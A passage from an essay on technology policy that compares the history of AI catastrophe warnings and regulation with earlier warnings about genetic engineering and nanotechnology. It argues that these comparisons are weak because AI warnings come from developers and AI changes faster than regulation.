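| Time from warning to binding rules | Under three years in the EU and California | Two years for scientists with NIH grants, about 12 for American companies generally | 20 years from Drexler's book to Berkeley's ordinance, and 17 from Joy's essay to the US reporting rule |
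| What led to payments | Pirated books and injuries to chatbot users | Unapproved crops that cost farmers sales | Unproven claims about killing germs |

The times aren't strictly comparable, because AI warnings are older than the 2023 letters and Drexler's first readers had nothing to regulate. The last row is more striking, since none of these payments was for the catastrophe people had warned about. That is partly inevitable, because no such catastrophe has happened and courts rarely award damages for disasters that didn't occur.

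The comparison is weak mainly because many of today's warnings about AI come from companies that sell it. The biologists in 1974 had no product to sell, and the nanotechnology industry tried to discredit the people warning about nanotechnology. We can't learn from either case what happens when a developer warns of disaster and then lobbies over the rules. But the nanotechnology companies' behaviour suggests that businesses normally expect such warnings to cost them money.

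In nanotechnology, the feared product was also easier to separate from the real one. A sunscreen company could truthfully say that its titanium dioxide would never copy itself. An AI developer can't offer the same reassurance, because the system people fear is a more capable version of the one it already sells. Arguments that made grey goo seem irrelevant to nanoparticle rules therefore don't transfer well to AI.

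The cases also aren't independent. *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies' Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* explains that people who promoted nanotechnology had watched the public revolt against engineered crops and wanted to avoid another one. Some of their early interest in ethics and public consultation was a response to that revolt, so we can't count it as a separate example of what catastrophe warnings achieve.

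Finally, both earlier technologies became known for catastrophes that did not happen, so these cases make warnings look less useful than they might be in general. Officials also had more time to regulate them. The EPA could take eight years to move from a failed voluntary programme to a reporting rule because titanium dioxide changed little in that time. An AI rule that took eight years would apply to models very different from the ones that prompted it.
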